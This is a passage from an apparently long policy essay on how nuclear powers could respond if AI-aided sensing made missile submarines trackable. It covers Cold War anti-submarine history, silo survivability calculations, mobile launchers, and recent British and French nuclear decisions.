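American missile submarines patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific alone, without most of the protection a boat has in a bastion, and rely on distance and silence. If the ten hunters in Stefanick's example had to search an area ten times as large, they would have about a 26% chance of finding any particular boat in 180 days. They would have about a one in 50,000 chance of finding all eight boats at sea, even if they could hear an American submarine 10 kilometres away.

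The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of uncrewed vessels could one day expose the American fleet. Stefanick considers a relay in which each underwater vehicle follows a submarine and, when low on energy, calls another to take over. If calls carry 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 vehicles, plus many more in transit or under repair. If calls carry 100 kilometres, it takes only about 1,000. But the submarine could easily hear a call that loud, so the threat depends more on quiet long-distance communication than on cheap vehicles.

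Cote argues that how hard a submarine is to hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. Defense One (2020) quotes him as saying that only the United States has the global presence and range of equipment to threaten even very quiet submarines, and adds that American boats leave port in largely uncontested waters. China still largely lacks that ability. Erickson's *Statement for the Record* (2026) describes Chinese submarine hunting as much weaker beyond the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Philippines. Russia's quieter attack submarines now patrol both the Atlantic and the Pacific, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to find an American missile boat.

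These facts apply to today's rivals and detection ranges. A sensor with ten times the range would cancel the benefit of hiding in an ocean ten times as large. Stefanick expects the United States to see an ocean-wide tracking system being built and to prepare jammers and decoys in time. But better software for existing sensors would give much less warning.

If stealth failed, the United States could bring its boats closer to home and guard them. Stefanick suggests that uncrewed vehicles could help near the submarine bases, but says this would require a major change in how Americans think about protecting these boats. Keeping the boats close to home would also give an enemy a smaller area to search, and guarding them would take attack submarines away from their current work. The American fleet is probably safer today than the Russian and Chinese fleets, but it has less experience than they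 do with the measures it would need if it could no longer hide.

### How Moscow answered American tracking

*Cold War ASW*, Cote's history of anti-submarine warfare hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the Soviet Union faced this problem for much of the Cold War. Early Soviet submarine-launched missiles had short ranges, so the boats had to enter the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of seabed microphones that used a layer of the ocean in which sound can travel for hundreds of miles. In July 1962, an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

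SOSUS gave only a rough position, which guided patrol aircraft and attack submarines to the area. An attack submarine then followed behind the Soviet boat, where the boat's sonar was weakest, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, aircraft and SOSUS could often find the boat again. The work was dangerous, and *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) reports that American submarines collided with the Soviet boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

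The Americans discovered the same weakness in their own fleet in 1961, when SOSUS tracked the missile submarine *George Washington* all the way across the Atlantic. The navy kept using the network to find noisy machinery in its boats, and designers tried to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect. Cote argues that the Soviet Union fell behind partly because its designers did not have to evade a comparable system at home.

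Moscow's first effective answer was to give its submarines longer-range missiles. The Delta class, introduced in 1973, was a modified version of an existing submarine and carried missiles with a range of about 3,500 to 4,500 miles. These submarines could hit American targets from the Barents Sea, so they no longer had to pass the SOSUS barriers. The rest of the Soviet navy could protect them there, which is how the bastions originated.

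The United States responded by planning to send attack submarines into the bastions. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, write that the strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines, both to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war and to keep the best Soviet attack submarines busy guarding them. At least three times in the 1980s, the US Navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly so that Moscow would notice.

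The Soviet Union took many years to build quieter submarines. American planners had expected them since the early 1960s, but the Victor III, the first quiet enough to surprise the US Navy, did not enter service until 1978. The Akula, which was nearly as quiet as American submarines, followed in the 1980s. Both were attack submarines, and Soviet missile submarines remained louder. Making a submarine quiet requires strict quality control at every supplier. When the American attack submarine *Gurnard* turned out to be surprisingly noisy, the US Navy traced the problem to many small defects in contractors' equipment rather than a design flaw. The Soviet navy had less power over its shipyards, which belonged to separate ministries.

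The evidence that the Americans could track Soviet submarines is much weaker for boats that stayed in the bastions than for those that crossed the Atlantic. Most outside analysts at the time doubted that the Americans could find many boats in shallow, defended water. Long and Green think these analysts underestimated American intelligence, and they point to reported taps on Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Much of the evidence is still secret. Soviet leaders acted as if the threat was real after a spy ring in the US Navy told them how exposed their boats were. But their fear doesn't show that the tracking worked, because the United States was trying to frighten them.

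The first Delta came 11 years after the detection off Barbados, and the Victor III came 16 years after it. The Soviets probably delayed partly because they didn't know how well SOSUS worked, since the US Navy restricted the use of its data to hide this. Moscow also had less reason to hurry because most of its deterrent was on land. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that land-based missiles were cheaper and that geography made submarines hard to deploy, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

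If new software exposed a fleet within months, the defender would not have time to develop longer-range missiles or quieter submarines, as Moscow did. It would have to rely on slower patrols, different waters, escorts and any decoys it had already bought and practised with. The Soviet case also suggests that putting longer-range missiles into an existing submarine design is faster than learning to build quiet submarines. China has already done this by fitting its current Type 094 boats with the JL-3 missile, which has a range of about 10,000 kilometres and can reach much of the United States from suitable waters.

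### What guarding submarines does to China's navy

Longer-range missiles let a submarine stay near home, but then the navy has to control the waters around it. Zhao argues that China's ballistic-missile submarines need substantial protection by ships, aircraft and attack submarines, and that this need will become an important reason for its conventional build-up. Neighbouring states may see these forces as an attempt to dominate the South China Sea or restrict navigation, and respond by arming themselves. A secure submarine fleet could reduce China's wish for more nuclear weapons, but protecting it could start a conventional arms race.

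Recent Chinese spending fits this account, though it has other explanations. According to Erickson, Chinese shipyards have launched seven Dongjian-class ocean surveillance ships since 2017. These would help China protect its missile submarines, but also fight the US Navy near Taiwan. Erickson says that attacking surface ships remains the Chinese navy's main undersea task. Protecting missile submarines is therefore probably one reason for the build-up but not the main one, although it would matter more if China's leaders came to believe that the submarines were trackable.

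Stefanick expects Chinese leaders to look for cheaper protection as their navy takes on more work far from home, since a destroyer guarding a bastion cannot escort a convoy in the Indian Ocean. Mines, seabed sensors and uncrewed vehicles could replace some of the guard ships. Quieter submarines could also need less protection. Erickson expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine and thinks it may be able to patrol the open ocean.

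### When a conventional war reaches a bastion

A bastion puts nuclear and conventional forces in the same waters. In a war over Taiwan, American submarines might enter the South China Sea to sink an invasion fleet and the attack submarines defending it. American forces might also destroy the patrol aircraft, surveillance ships and seabed cables that help China find those American submarines. These losses would leave China's missile submarines less protected, even if Washington had not ordered an attack on the missile submarines themselves.

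Zhao warns that Chinese leaders might mistake a hunt for their attack submarines for a hunt for their missile submarines. If a conventional torpedo sank a missile submarine, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to treat it as an ordinary naval loss or as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Zhao thinks growing pressure on the missile submarines could lead China to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That might encourage the United States to hunt them harder.

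American assurances might not convince China. In the 1980s the United States planned to threaten missile submarines during a conventional war, and in 2018 the head of its Pacific Command told Congress that China's missile-submarine capability "must be countered". He may have meant missile defence as much as submarine hunting, but Chinese planners could not safely assume so.

The hunters could also sink a missile submarine by mistake. The South China Sea is full of merchant ships, and Stefanick notes that their noise can make it harder to tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine. A crew that expects to meet an enemy attack submarine may have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Decoys and jamming meant to protect missile submarines would increase this danger if they made the submarines harder to identify. Keeping missile submarines well away from attack submarines would reduce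 the risk, but that is difficult in a small sea where attack submarines escort them.

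## Shifting the deterrent to land and air and enlarging arsenals

A government that no longer believed its submarines could stay hidden could put more of its warheads on land or on aircraft. It could build more missile silos than its enemy has warheads to target them, put missiles on mobile launchers, or keep bombers ready to take off before an attack lands. An enemy could counter these measures by building more warheads, tracking the launchers or cutting the warning time, but to disarm the state it would have to do this as well as find the submarines.

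### If American submarines lost their stealth

In 2014 the US Defense Department released *Minimum Deterrence*, a study that considers what Washington could do if its submarines became trackable. It was written mainly to rebut proposals for a small American arsenal carried mostly by submarines. Supporters of those proposals assumed that the submarines would stay hidden for decades.

The study lists two measures that would work fairly quickly. The navy could keep its missile submarines in a bastion near the American coast (an extreme version would put them in the Great Lakes), and the air force could put some bombers back on alert. From 1957 until September 1991, American crews kept fuelled and armed heavy bombers on alert, either on the ground or in the air.

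The other options are slower. The United States could design another generation of submarines with better stealth and stronger self-defence, develop mobile launchers, or put long-range nuclear missiles on other ships and submarines. The navy designed the planned Columbia class for nuclear deterrence alone, without the full sensors and weapons of an attack submarine, so a boat that was detected would be poorly equipped to defend itself.

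*Minimum Deterrence* warns that a crash programme to develop such weapons would be extremely expensive and risky, and still would not produce usable forces quickly. The study gives no price or timetable of its own. How long the programme took would depend on whether American industry still had the necessary factories and skills. In 2009, a bipartisan commission complained that the United States planned no new missile production for more than a decade.

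Russian and Chinese experience since then supports part of the warning. Russia meant to field the Sarmat, a heavy silo missile, in 2018. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged its silo, and Kristensen and colleagues found none on duty in March 2026, although a test flight succeeded that May. China has moved much faster. It started building three missile silo fields in March 2020, and they now contain 320 silos, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. But haste or corruption led to defects. US intelligence reported in early 2024 that some silo lids did not work well enough to launch the missiles, and satellite images that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos, probably for repairs. China was probably faster largely because it was digging silos for a type of missile it already made, while Russia was developing a new one.

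Benjamin Friedman, Christopher Preble and Matt Fay of the Cato Institute, a think tank, argued in 2013 that Washington would not need to hurry. They expected American intelligence to notice a threat to the submarines in time to rebuild another part of the arsenal or hide some cruise missiles or bombs in secret locations. The navy looks for such threats through a classified programme that cost about $35 million a year when the study appeared. But if new software on old sensors exposed the submarines, Washington might learn of it too late to do anything except keep them in a defended bastion and rely on bombers.

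### How many silo missiles would survive

The United States keeps all its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos. Drawing on RAND Corporation research, *Minimum Deterrence* estimates that an attacker would need two warheads for a roughly 90% chance of destroying each silo. If the warheads fail for unrelated reasons, this implies that each has about a 68% chance of success, since both would then fail about 10% of the time (0.32² ≈ 0.10). If both had the same guidance fault, the second would add little.

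An attack on the whole US silo force would take more than 900 warheads and leave about 50 missiles. These figures fit a force of 450 loaded silos, with two warheads aimed at each and a tenth of the missiles surviving. The United States now loads only 400 of its silos, so about 40 missiles would survive. With one warhead each, they would have less than half as many warheads as a single missile submarine carries on average.

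The study compares this with a force that Global Zero, a disarmament campaign, proposed in 2012. That force would have had ten missile submarines and ten B-2 bombers, on no more than three bases. If an enemy had already destroyed the submarines at sea, six warheads, two on each base, would eliminate the rest. By this measure, the silos raise the number of warheads needed to disarm the United States from six to more than 900.

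Russia has enough warheads for such an attack, which would use half of the roughly 1,796 strategic warheads it deploys. China's whole stockpile is only about 620 warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that its intercontinental missiles can deliver a little over 400. Even one warhead for each loaded American silo would use nearly all of those. If either country could track submarines, silos would therefore protect the American deterrent much better against China than against Russia, at least until China's arsenal grows.

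Snyder (2018), in the Arms Control Association's *The Future of the ICBM Force*, argues that silo missiles are still a poor hedge, because missile guidance keeps improving and silos cannot move. The usual formula gives a warhead's chance of destroying a silo as 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²), where *R* is how close the warhead has to explode to destroy the silo and *C* is the radius within which half of all such warheads land. For an 800-kiloton Russian warhead, Snyder gives 88% when *C* is 200 metres and 98% when it is 150 metres. Both figures imply an *R* of about 350 metres. With that *R*, the 68% behind the RAND estimate would correspond to a *C* of about 270 metres, so reducing *C* by 120 metres would cut a silo's chance of surviving one warhead from 32% to 2%.

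| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Survivors of 400 missiles, one warhead per silo | Survivors, two warheads per silo |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | About 126 | 40 |
| 88% | 48 | About 6 |
| 98% | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

Snyder acknowledges that 98% may overstate current Russian accuracy. The figure also leaves out missile failures. If one in five missiles failed, it would fall to about 78%, and two warheads from separate missiles would leave about 19 survivors. An attacker cannot test the reliability of 800 missiles launched at once, so its planners would have to guess which row of the table applied.

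Defenders of the silos also value them as a "sponge" that would soak up enemy warheads. James Mattis told senators in 2017, before he became defence secretary, that an enemy would have to commit two, three or four weapons to each silo. Snyder replies that Russia could spend two on each of the 400 missiles and still have 750 of the 1,550 warheads that a treaty then allowed, more than enough to destroy American society. The silos are also in the middle of the United States. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on the silo force, then more than twice as large, would kill between 2.4 million and 15 million people.

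The surviving missiles might also be hard to use. American silo missiles have to fly over Russia to reach China or North Korea, and Russian leaders might think Russia was the target. If China had found the submarines, the United States would be relying on the weapons most likely to bring Russia into the war. Washington could lose fewer missiles by launching them before the enemy's warheads arrived, but Snyder considers the risk of acting on a false alarm unacceptable.

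Much of this case depends on the submarines staying hidden, which Snyder expects. He counts only 13 targets in an American force without silo missiles: eight submarines at sea, two submarine bases and three bomber bases. If an enemy could destroy the eight submarines, it would need ten warheads to target the remaining five bases with two each. His figures are a good reason to doubt that silos could guarantee retaliation against Russia. They also show how exposed the United States would be if it gave up its silos and then lost its submarines.

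Snyder suggests two ways that land-based missiles could provide more protection. The air force could keep fewer missiles and move them among the 400 silos, so that an enemy who could not tell which silos were empty would have to attack them all. Or Washington could develop a mobile launcher and deploy it only if a threat to the submarines appeared. He doubts that the second option is politically possible, because it would need a lot of land and would probably cost more than new silo missiles. The Pentagon then expected those to cost from $85 billion to more than $140 billion.

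China may already benefit from empty silos, whether or not it planned to. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. If the true number is 100, an attacker that cannot tell which silos are loaded would need 640 warheads to aim two at each of the 320 silos, or more than six per missile. Outsiders disagree on the number. SIPRI (2026) writes that China had loaded hundreds by January, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

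A state can also defend its missile fields, which is easier than defending cities because only some of the missiles have to survive. Russia is giving its upgraded silos new air defences, along with remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers, and China's fields include what may be air defence sites. These are probably more useful against drones, cruise missiles and intruders than against incoming nuclear warheads. Interceptors in orbit, which would destroy missiles soon after launch, look like a poor alternative. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that such a system would need thousands to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites would need regular replacement, and Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

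### Bombers that leave in time

Bombers offer the quickest way to avoid depending on five bases. Spreading them over 30 airfields would raise the number of warheads needed to hit them on the ground from 6 to 60, which a large nuclear power could still spare. Keeping them on alert matters more, because a bomber that has taken off no longer depends on its base. A president can also send bombers up on a doubtful warning and then recall them, which nobody can do with a missile. But the United States has only 65 nuclear-capable bombers. Constant alert wears out crews and aircraft, and the bombers that escape still have to get their weapons past air defences.

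Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that an enemy who saw preparations to disperse bombers or mobile launchers might strike before the bombers or launchers left. Satellite cameras would often miss these preparations. Fetter and Sankaran used a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were in daylight and clear of cloud less than 1% of the time. Radar satellites can image bases at night and through cloud, so they would increase the danger.

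The same danger applies to a state that relies on mobile launchers, since most of them sit in garrisons in peacetime. A submarine on patrol is already hidden when a crisis begins, but a launcher has to leave its garrison to hide, possibly while the enemy is watching.

### Whether trucks would be easier to find

The United States nearly built mobile launchers in the 1980s, after the Soviet Union deployed large missiles with enough warheads to threaten American silos. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988) describes plans to put the Peacekeeper missile, which carried several warheads, on railway cars and the single-warhead Midgetman on road vehicles. It expresses concern that budgets, arms control and politics would stop the plans. President George H. W. Bush cancelled them after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the United States would have to start almost from the beginning.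 Russia and China already have mobile launchers and could add to them.

A discovery that exposed submarines would not automatically expose mobile missile launchers, because the search for submarines relies mainly on sound and the search for launchers mainly on satellites. But both searches use software to recognise a target among many similar objects and join separate sightings into a track. A general advance in AI might therefore help with both, while better sonar would not help find launchers.

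Searching for vehicles on land from space requires radar, because cameras can see the ground for only about 30% of hours on average, according to Fetter and Sankaran's calculations. One kind of radar makes detailed images, and another compares the frequency of echoes to pick out moving vehicles. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build and about as much again to operate for 20 years. At a resolution of one metre, it could have watched a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Watching the area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites.

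Radar satellites have since become much smaller. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with roughly $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 design. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth of the area a larger one would. Matching one large satellite's coverage would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of covering a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. The main gains are cheaper launches and, with more satellites in orbit, more frequent passes over each place.

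In his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald designed sets of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect mobile launchers, and worked out how an attacker would place its warheads given the remaining uncertainty about each launcher's position. In his model, tracking the launchers required at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system.

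Some of these countermeasures need very little technology. Radar that detects movement loses a vehicle when it stops, and Chinese crews can park in tunnels dispersed across large mountain areas. Crews can also use camouflage and decoys, or communicate by landline so that satellites have no radio signal to locate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary heavy lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that satellites could not have told it apart from hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. If software examined 300,000 lorries and mistook one in a thousand for a launcher, it would report 300 false launchers, nearly as many as Russia has intercontinental missiles.

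Analysts disagree about how easily mobile launchers can be tracked, partly because they disagree about how well crews hide them. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who think mobile launchers are increasingly vulnerable, assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that nobody interferes with the sensors or their data. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that such work greatly underestimates the difficulty because it assumes crews will operate their launchers badly. He concludes that simple changes in operation can protect the launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future.

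Even if an attacker can track a mobile launcher well, the launcher, like a submarine, can move while the weapon is on its way. Suppose a satellite saw a launcher 24 minutes ago, the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could be anywhere within 36 kilometres of where it was seen, a circle of about 4,100 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 80 warheads to cover the circle. The attacker would need far fewer if the launcher were confined to a few roads or if the strike came sooner. About six warheads could cover the area if they arrived ten minutes after the last sighting.

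Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concludes that the size of the American arsenal means the survival of China's DF-31 mobile missiles "is not guaranteed", but doubts that a proposed American radar system could follow them if their crews took fairly simple precautions. Kristensen and colleagues are more confident in China's ability to retaliate, and consider it impossible to prevent at least some of its missiles from surviving. The two judgements are compatible, because an attacker might destroy most of the launchers and still face retaliation from the rest.

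MacDonald's argument from countermeasures is more durable than his argument from cost, because satellites and launches could become cheaper within a few years. The countermeasures also have to work only once, in a war, and an attacker may never see them all in peacetime, which makes it hard to train software to defeat them. But Snyder expects threats to mobile missiles to appear before threats to submarines. A state that bought mobile launchers because AI had made its submarines trackable might find that AI had already made the launchers easier to track too. The launchers would be a reliable backup only if their crews practised the cheap precautions and could leave their garrisons in time.

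Russia appears to take the danger from satellites seriously. It has equipped at least five mobile missile divisions with the Peresvet laser, officially to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites. Russian commanders have also spoken of a new mobile missile with more emphasis on stealth, but did not mention it in their annual interviews in 2024 or 2025.

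### Why arsenals are growing now

States are already enlarging or rebuilding their land-based forces, although nobody has shown that missile submarines are trackable. Little of this activity is therefore evidence of how states would respond if the submarines became trackable.

China's buildup is the one most clearly linked to fear that its nuclear forces would not survive an attack. Its stockpile of about 620 warheads is growing faster than any other, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030, although it reported slower production in 2024. Most of the new silos are deep inside the country, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Chinese missile units practise surviving a nuclear attack, and the government is improving its early warning. Kristensen and colleagues point to another motive in Chinese doctrine, which gives nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance".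 This may mean making up for American military advantages elsewhere.

Fear for its submarines can explain little of China's nuclear buildup. They carry about an eighth of its warheads, and China is building more of the current class as well as a new one, which would be odd if it expected submarines to become trackable soon. It seems to be responding to the threat of an American attack on its land-based missiles. If its submarines became trackable too, China could extend the buildup, but it would eventually need more plutonium. It has about 2.9 tonnes, enough for about 1,000 warheads. By some estimates, two new reactors could produce another 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 100 extra warheads annually at the same rate, though China says the reactors are for civilian use.

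Russia is mostly replacing old missiles. It has about 4,400 warheads and 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, and its ICBM force has shrunk for three decades as it has replaced Soviet missiles with fewer new ones. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of the stockpile this year largely because they changed how they count shorter-range weapons. Russia fears American missile defence and wants to match the United States, and it also seems to want its nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces.

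Russia could quickly deploy more warheads by taking them out of storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%, now that the treaty limiting them has expired. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, loading more warheads onto submarines could take months, and adding them to the ICBM force could take years. If the submarines were trackable, the warheads added to them would be vulnerable to attack.

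Adding warheads to silo missiles would strengthen retaliation, but it would also let an attacker destroy more warheads with each one it used. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of the 400 American missiles and 40 survived, loading three warheads on each missile instead of one would raise retaliation from 40 warheads to 120. However, each pair of attacking warheads would destroy an average of 2.7 American warheads instead of 0.9. Unlike building more silos or vehicles, adding warheads to existing missiles would not give the attacker more targets to hit.

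*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. The United States has long planned to replace its 400 silo missiles one for one. Pressure to go further comes mainly from what rivals are building. SIPRI reports that American advocates of expansion cite China's new deployments. Kristensen and colleagues link American, British and French decisions to enlarge their arsenals partly to Russia's modernisation and its threats during the war in Ukraine. None of these explanations involves trackable submarines.

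China's new silos show how one state's effort to protect its arsenal can give another a reason to enlarge its own. A 2012 Global Zero target list, which Snyder reproduces, assigned 150 American warheads to 75 Chinese silos, probably more silos than China then had. At two warheads per silo, the 350 silos China has built or started in recent years would require 700. An American planner who wanted to limit the damage China could do in a war would want those warheads, though one who only wanted to deter China could leave the silos alone. China would have reason to see the warheads as a threat to the silos it had built for safety.

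Better tracking can start the same competition. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, warns that states may build more nuclear weapons to offset an enemy's improved ability to follow their mobile launchers. However, Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about survival and less likely to overreact in a crisis. That benefit would disappear if China's rivals built enough warheads and sensors to offset the larger arsenal.

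## Britain and France, which depend most on submarines

If missile submarines became trackable, Britain and France would be vulnerable sooner than the other nuclear states, because each normally has only about one on patrol, while the United States has eight or more at sea. An attacker with a 90% chance of sinking the one British submarine on patrol would have the same chance of destroying all the missiles Britain had hidden at sea, and there may be no second submarine at sea to warn.

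Janes notes that Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in the late 1990s and has since relied solely on the Trident missiles carried by its four Vanguard-class submarines. In the Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder*, Peter Watkins, a former senior defence official, and William Freer point out that a breakthrough in detection would probably affect all the major nuclear powers, but that all except Britain would have a second system to fall back on.

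France's second system is small. According to the Council on Geostrategy, it has about 50 air-launched cruise missiles with a range of around 600 kilometres, carried by two squadrons of Rafale fighters. Moscow is about 2,300 kilometres from the Rafale base at Saint-Dizier, so a pilot attacking it from there would have to fly about 1,700 kilometres before firing. A successor missile planned for the mid-2030s, with a range of over 1,000 kilometres, would shorten that flight. The aircraft would still have to take off before an attack destroyed their bases.

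### What Britain compared in 2013

The Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) examined whether Britain could replace its missile submarines with another system. It judged each option on readiness, reach, survivability, destructive power and resolve, meaning whether an enemy would believe Britain was prepared to fire. It looked ahead to 2060 and considered only systems that would cost no more to buy than new Trident submarines. The review made no recommendation, but its findings clearly favoured submarines.

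| Option | How it would survive | Main objections in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Four ballistic-missile submarines | Hiding far from the enemy | Cost of building the boats |
| Five attack submarines with cruise missiles | Hiding, but closer to the target | New warhead, shorter range |
| 36 F-35 fighters with cruise missiles | Dispersing and taking off in time | New warhead, vulnerable bases |
| Six large aircraft with cruise missiles | Dispersing and taking off in time | New warhead, vulnerable bases |
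| Two silo bases with 12 Trident missiles each | Distance between the bases, some hardening | Known location, pressure to launch on warning |

The officials rejected mobile launchers early. Britain had never operated any, neither the United States nor France had one to sell, and moving and guarding them on British soil looked risky. The officials also considered a fleet of three missile submarines, but their modelling suggested it would leave several unplanned gaps in patrols over 20 years. Britain had kept up continuous patrols with four boats since 1969.

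Britain chose submarines partly because they could hide and partly because the alternatives would not have been ready in time. The Cabinet Office estimated that a new Trident warhead would take 17 years to develop and cost £4 billion. A cruise-missile warhead would take 24 years, and a warhead for either a cruise missile or a bomb would cost £8 billion to £10 billion. Britain's weapons scientists had spent years working almost solely on Trident, and they could not carry out a nuclear test. If they had started in 2016, the first cruise-missile warhead would have been ready in about 2040, after the last Vanguard submarine had worn out.

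To fill the gap, Britain would have had to build two new missile submarines anyway, which made every alternative more expensive than building three or four submarines. Without those two boats, the aircraft would have cost less over their lifetime than the submarines but would have been a weaker deterrent. In its *Commentary on the UK Trident Alternatives Review*, BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank, objects that the estimated lead times appear to rule out many of the alternatives.

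That objection is stronger today. Britain is building four Dreadnought-class submarines to replace the Vanguards in the 2030s, so it would no longer need to buy extra boats to cover the wait for a new warhead. A government choosing now would be deciding whether to add a second system to its submarines, a different question from the one officials answered in 2013.

### The ranking if submarines could be tracked

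The review says little about tracking. It says that methods may improve, but that submarines are expected to remain much harder to track than ships, silos or air bases. If this proved wrong, ballistic-missile submarines would lose their main advantage. Submarines with cruise missiles would be even worse off, because they have to operate closer to the enemy.

Silos would not become safer. If each attacking warhead had a 68% chance of destroying a silo, as in RAND's estimate for American silos, Russia could aim two warheads at each of Britain's 24 silos and expect about two missiles to survive. That would take 48 warheads, less than 3% of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. The British design also packed its silos closely together to save land, so one explosion might destroy several.

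Despite Britain's small size, mobile launchers could survive an attack if they used public roads across the country, but probably not if the government confined them to army land. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 4 kilometres, an attacker would need more than 4,000 warheads to cover all of Great Britain, but only about eight to cover Salisbury Plain, the country's largest military training area. However, nuclear missiles on public roads would be hard to guard, and putting them there would be politically very difficult.

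Aircraft would probably become the leading alternative, although they would be a poor substitute for a hidden submarine. The Cabinet Office's review suggests spreading them over several bases, some in allied countries, so that an attacker would have to hit every base at once and might have to attack a third state. Crews at high readiness would have to take off within minutes. The aircraft's cruise missiles would each carry one warhead and have to get past air defences, which are cheaper and more common than defences against ballistic missiles. The review concludes that such a force might deter a major nuclear power only with help from allies.

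Aircraft make more sense as an addition to submarines. If an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking the boat on patrol and a 90% chance of destroying the aircraft, and the two outcomes are independent, it has an 81% chance of destroying both. A second boat at sea would give the same figure, but one new sensor could expose both boats without exposing the aircraft.

Britain's difficulty is developing a cruise-missile warhead. On the 2013 estimate, this would take 24 years, so work that began in 2027 would finish in about 2051. A rushed programme might take 19 years, but the officials considered it very risky. AI could speed up the computer modelling, but physical trials limit how fast the first decade or so of work can go.

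As a shortcut, Watkins and Freer propose a new air-launched weapon designed around Britain's existing Trident warhead or its planned replacement, Astraea. According to the review, a warhead designed for a ballistic missile is very unlikely to survive in a cruise missile, because a Trident warhead sits for years in a sheltered tube, while one on a fighter has to withstand repeated handling and buffeting in flight. Reusing Astraea's components might still save time, but nobody has publicly shown how much.

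France already makes a warhead for an air-launched missile. If its submarines became trackable, it could build more of these missiles and buy more Rafale jets to carry them. This would take years, but probably not decades.

### What London and Paris have decided since 2025

In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join the NATO mission in which European aircraft can carry American nuclear bombs. The government called this the biggest strengthening of Britain's nuclear posture in a generation. But the bombs, B61-12s, belong to the United States. Bowen explains in *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* that they stay in American custody until Washington releases them. If an enemy sank the British submarine on patrol and the American president refused to release the bombs, the F-35As would have no nuclear weapons to carry.

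Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) concludes that the F-35As will give NATO some redundancy without improving Britain's own deterrence. The squadron will also train pilots, and the Council on Geostrategy doubts that 12 aircraft can handle both training and the NATO role well.

Parliament's Defence Committee asked the government why it had ruled out a second nuclear system of Britain's own. According to Allison, ministers replied in January 2026 that submarines remained "the most effective and proportionate means" of deterrence, and gave the submarines' survivability as one reason. Britain plans to spend £63 billion over four years on its nuclear programme, including the Dreadnought submarines and the Astraea warhead.

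France has gone further. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992, from a stockpile of just under 300, and said France would stop disclosing the total. He also announced "forward deterrence", under which France may temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026). Eight European countries are to cooperate with France, but they get no automatic guarantee (Sorrentino, *Macron will increase number of nukes*, 2026). Dispersing Rafale jets to allied bases would make them harder to destroy on the ground, much as the British officials suggested for their own aircraft in 2013.

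The two countries are also coordinating their forces more closely, though each still decides alone whether to fire. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 they said for the first time that their nuclear forces, while independent, could be coordinated. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) expects coordination to cover operations such as submarine patrols. In October 2026 British Typhoon fighters escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in November to use each other's trial facilities.

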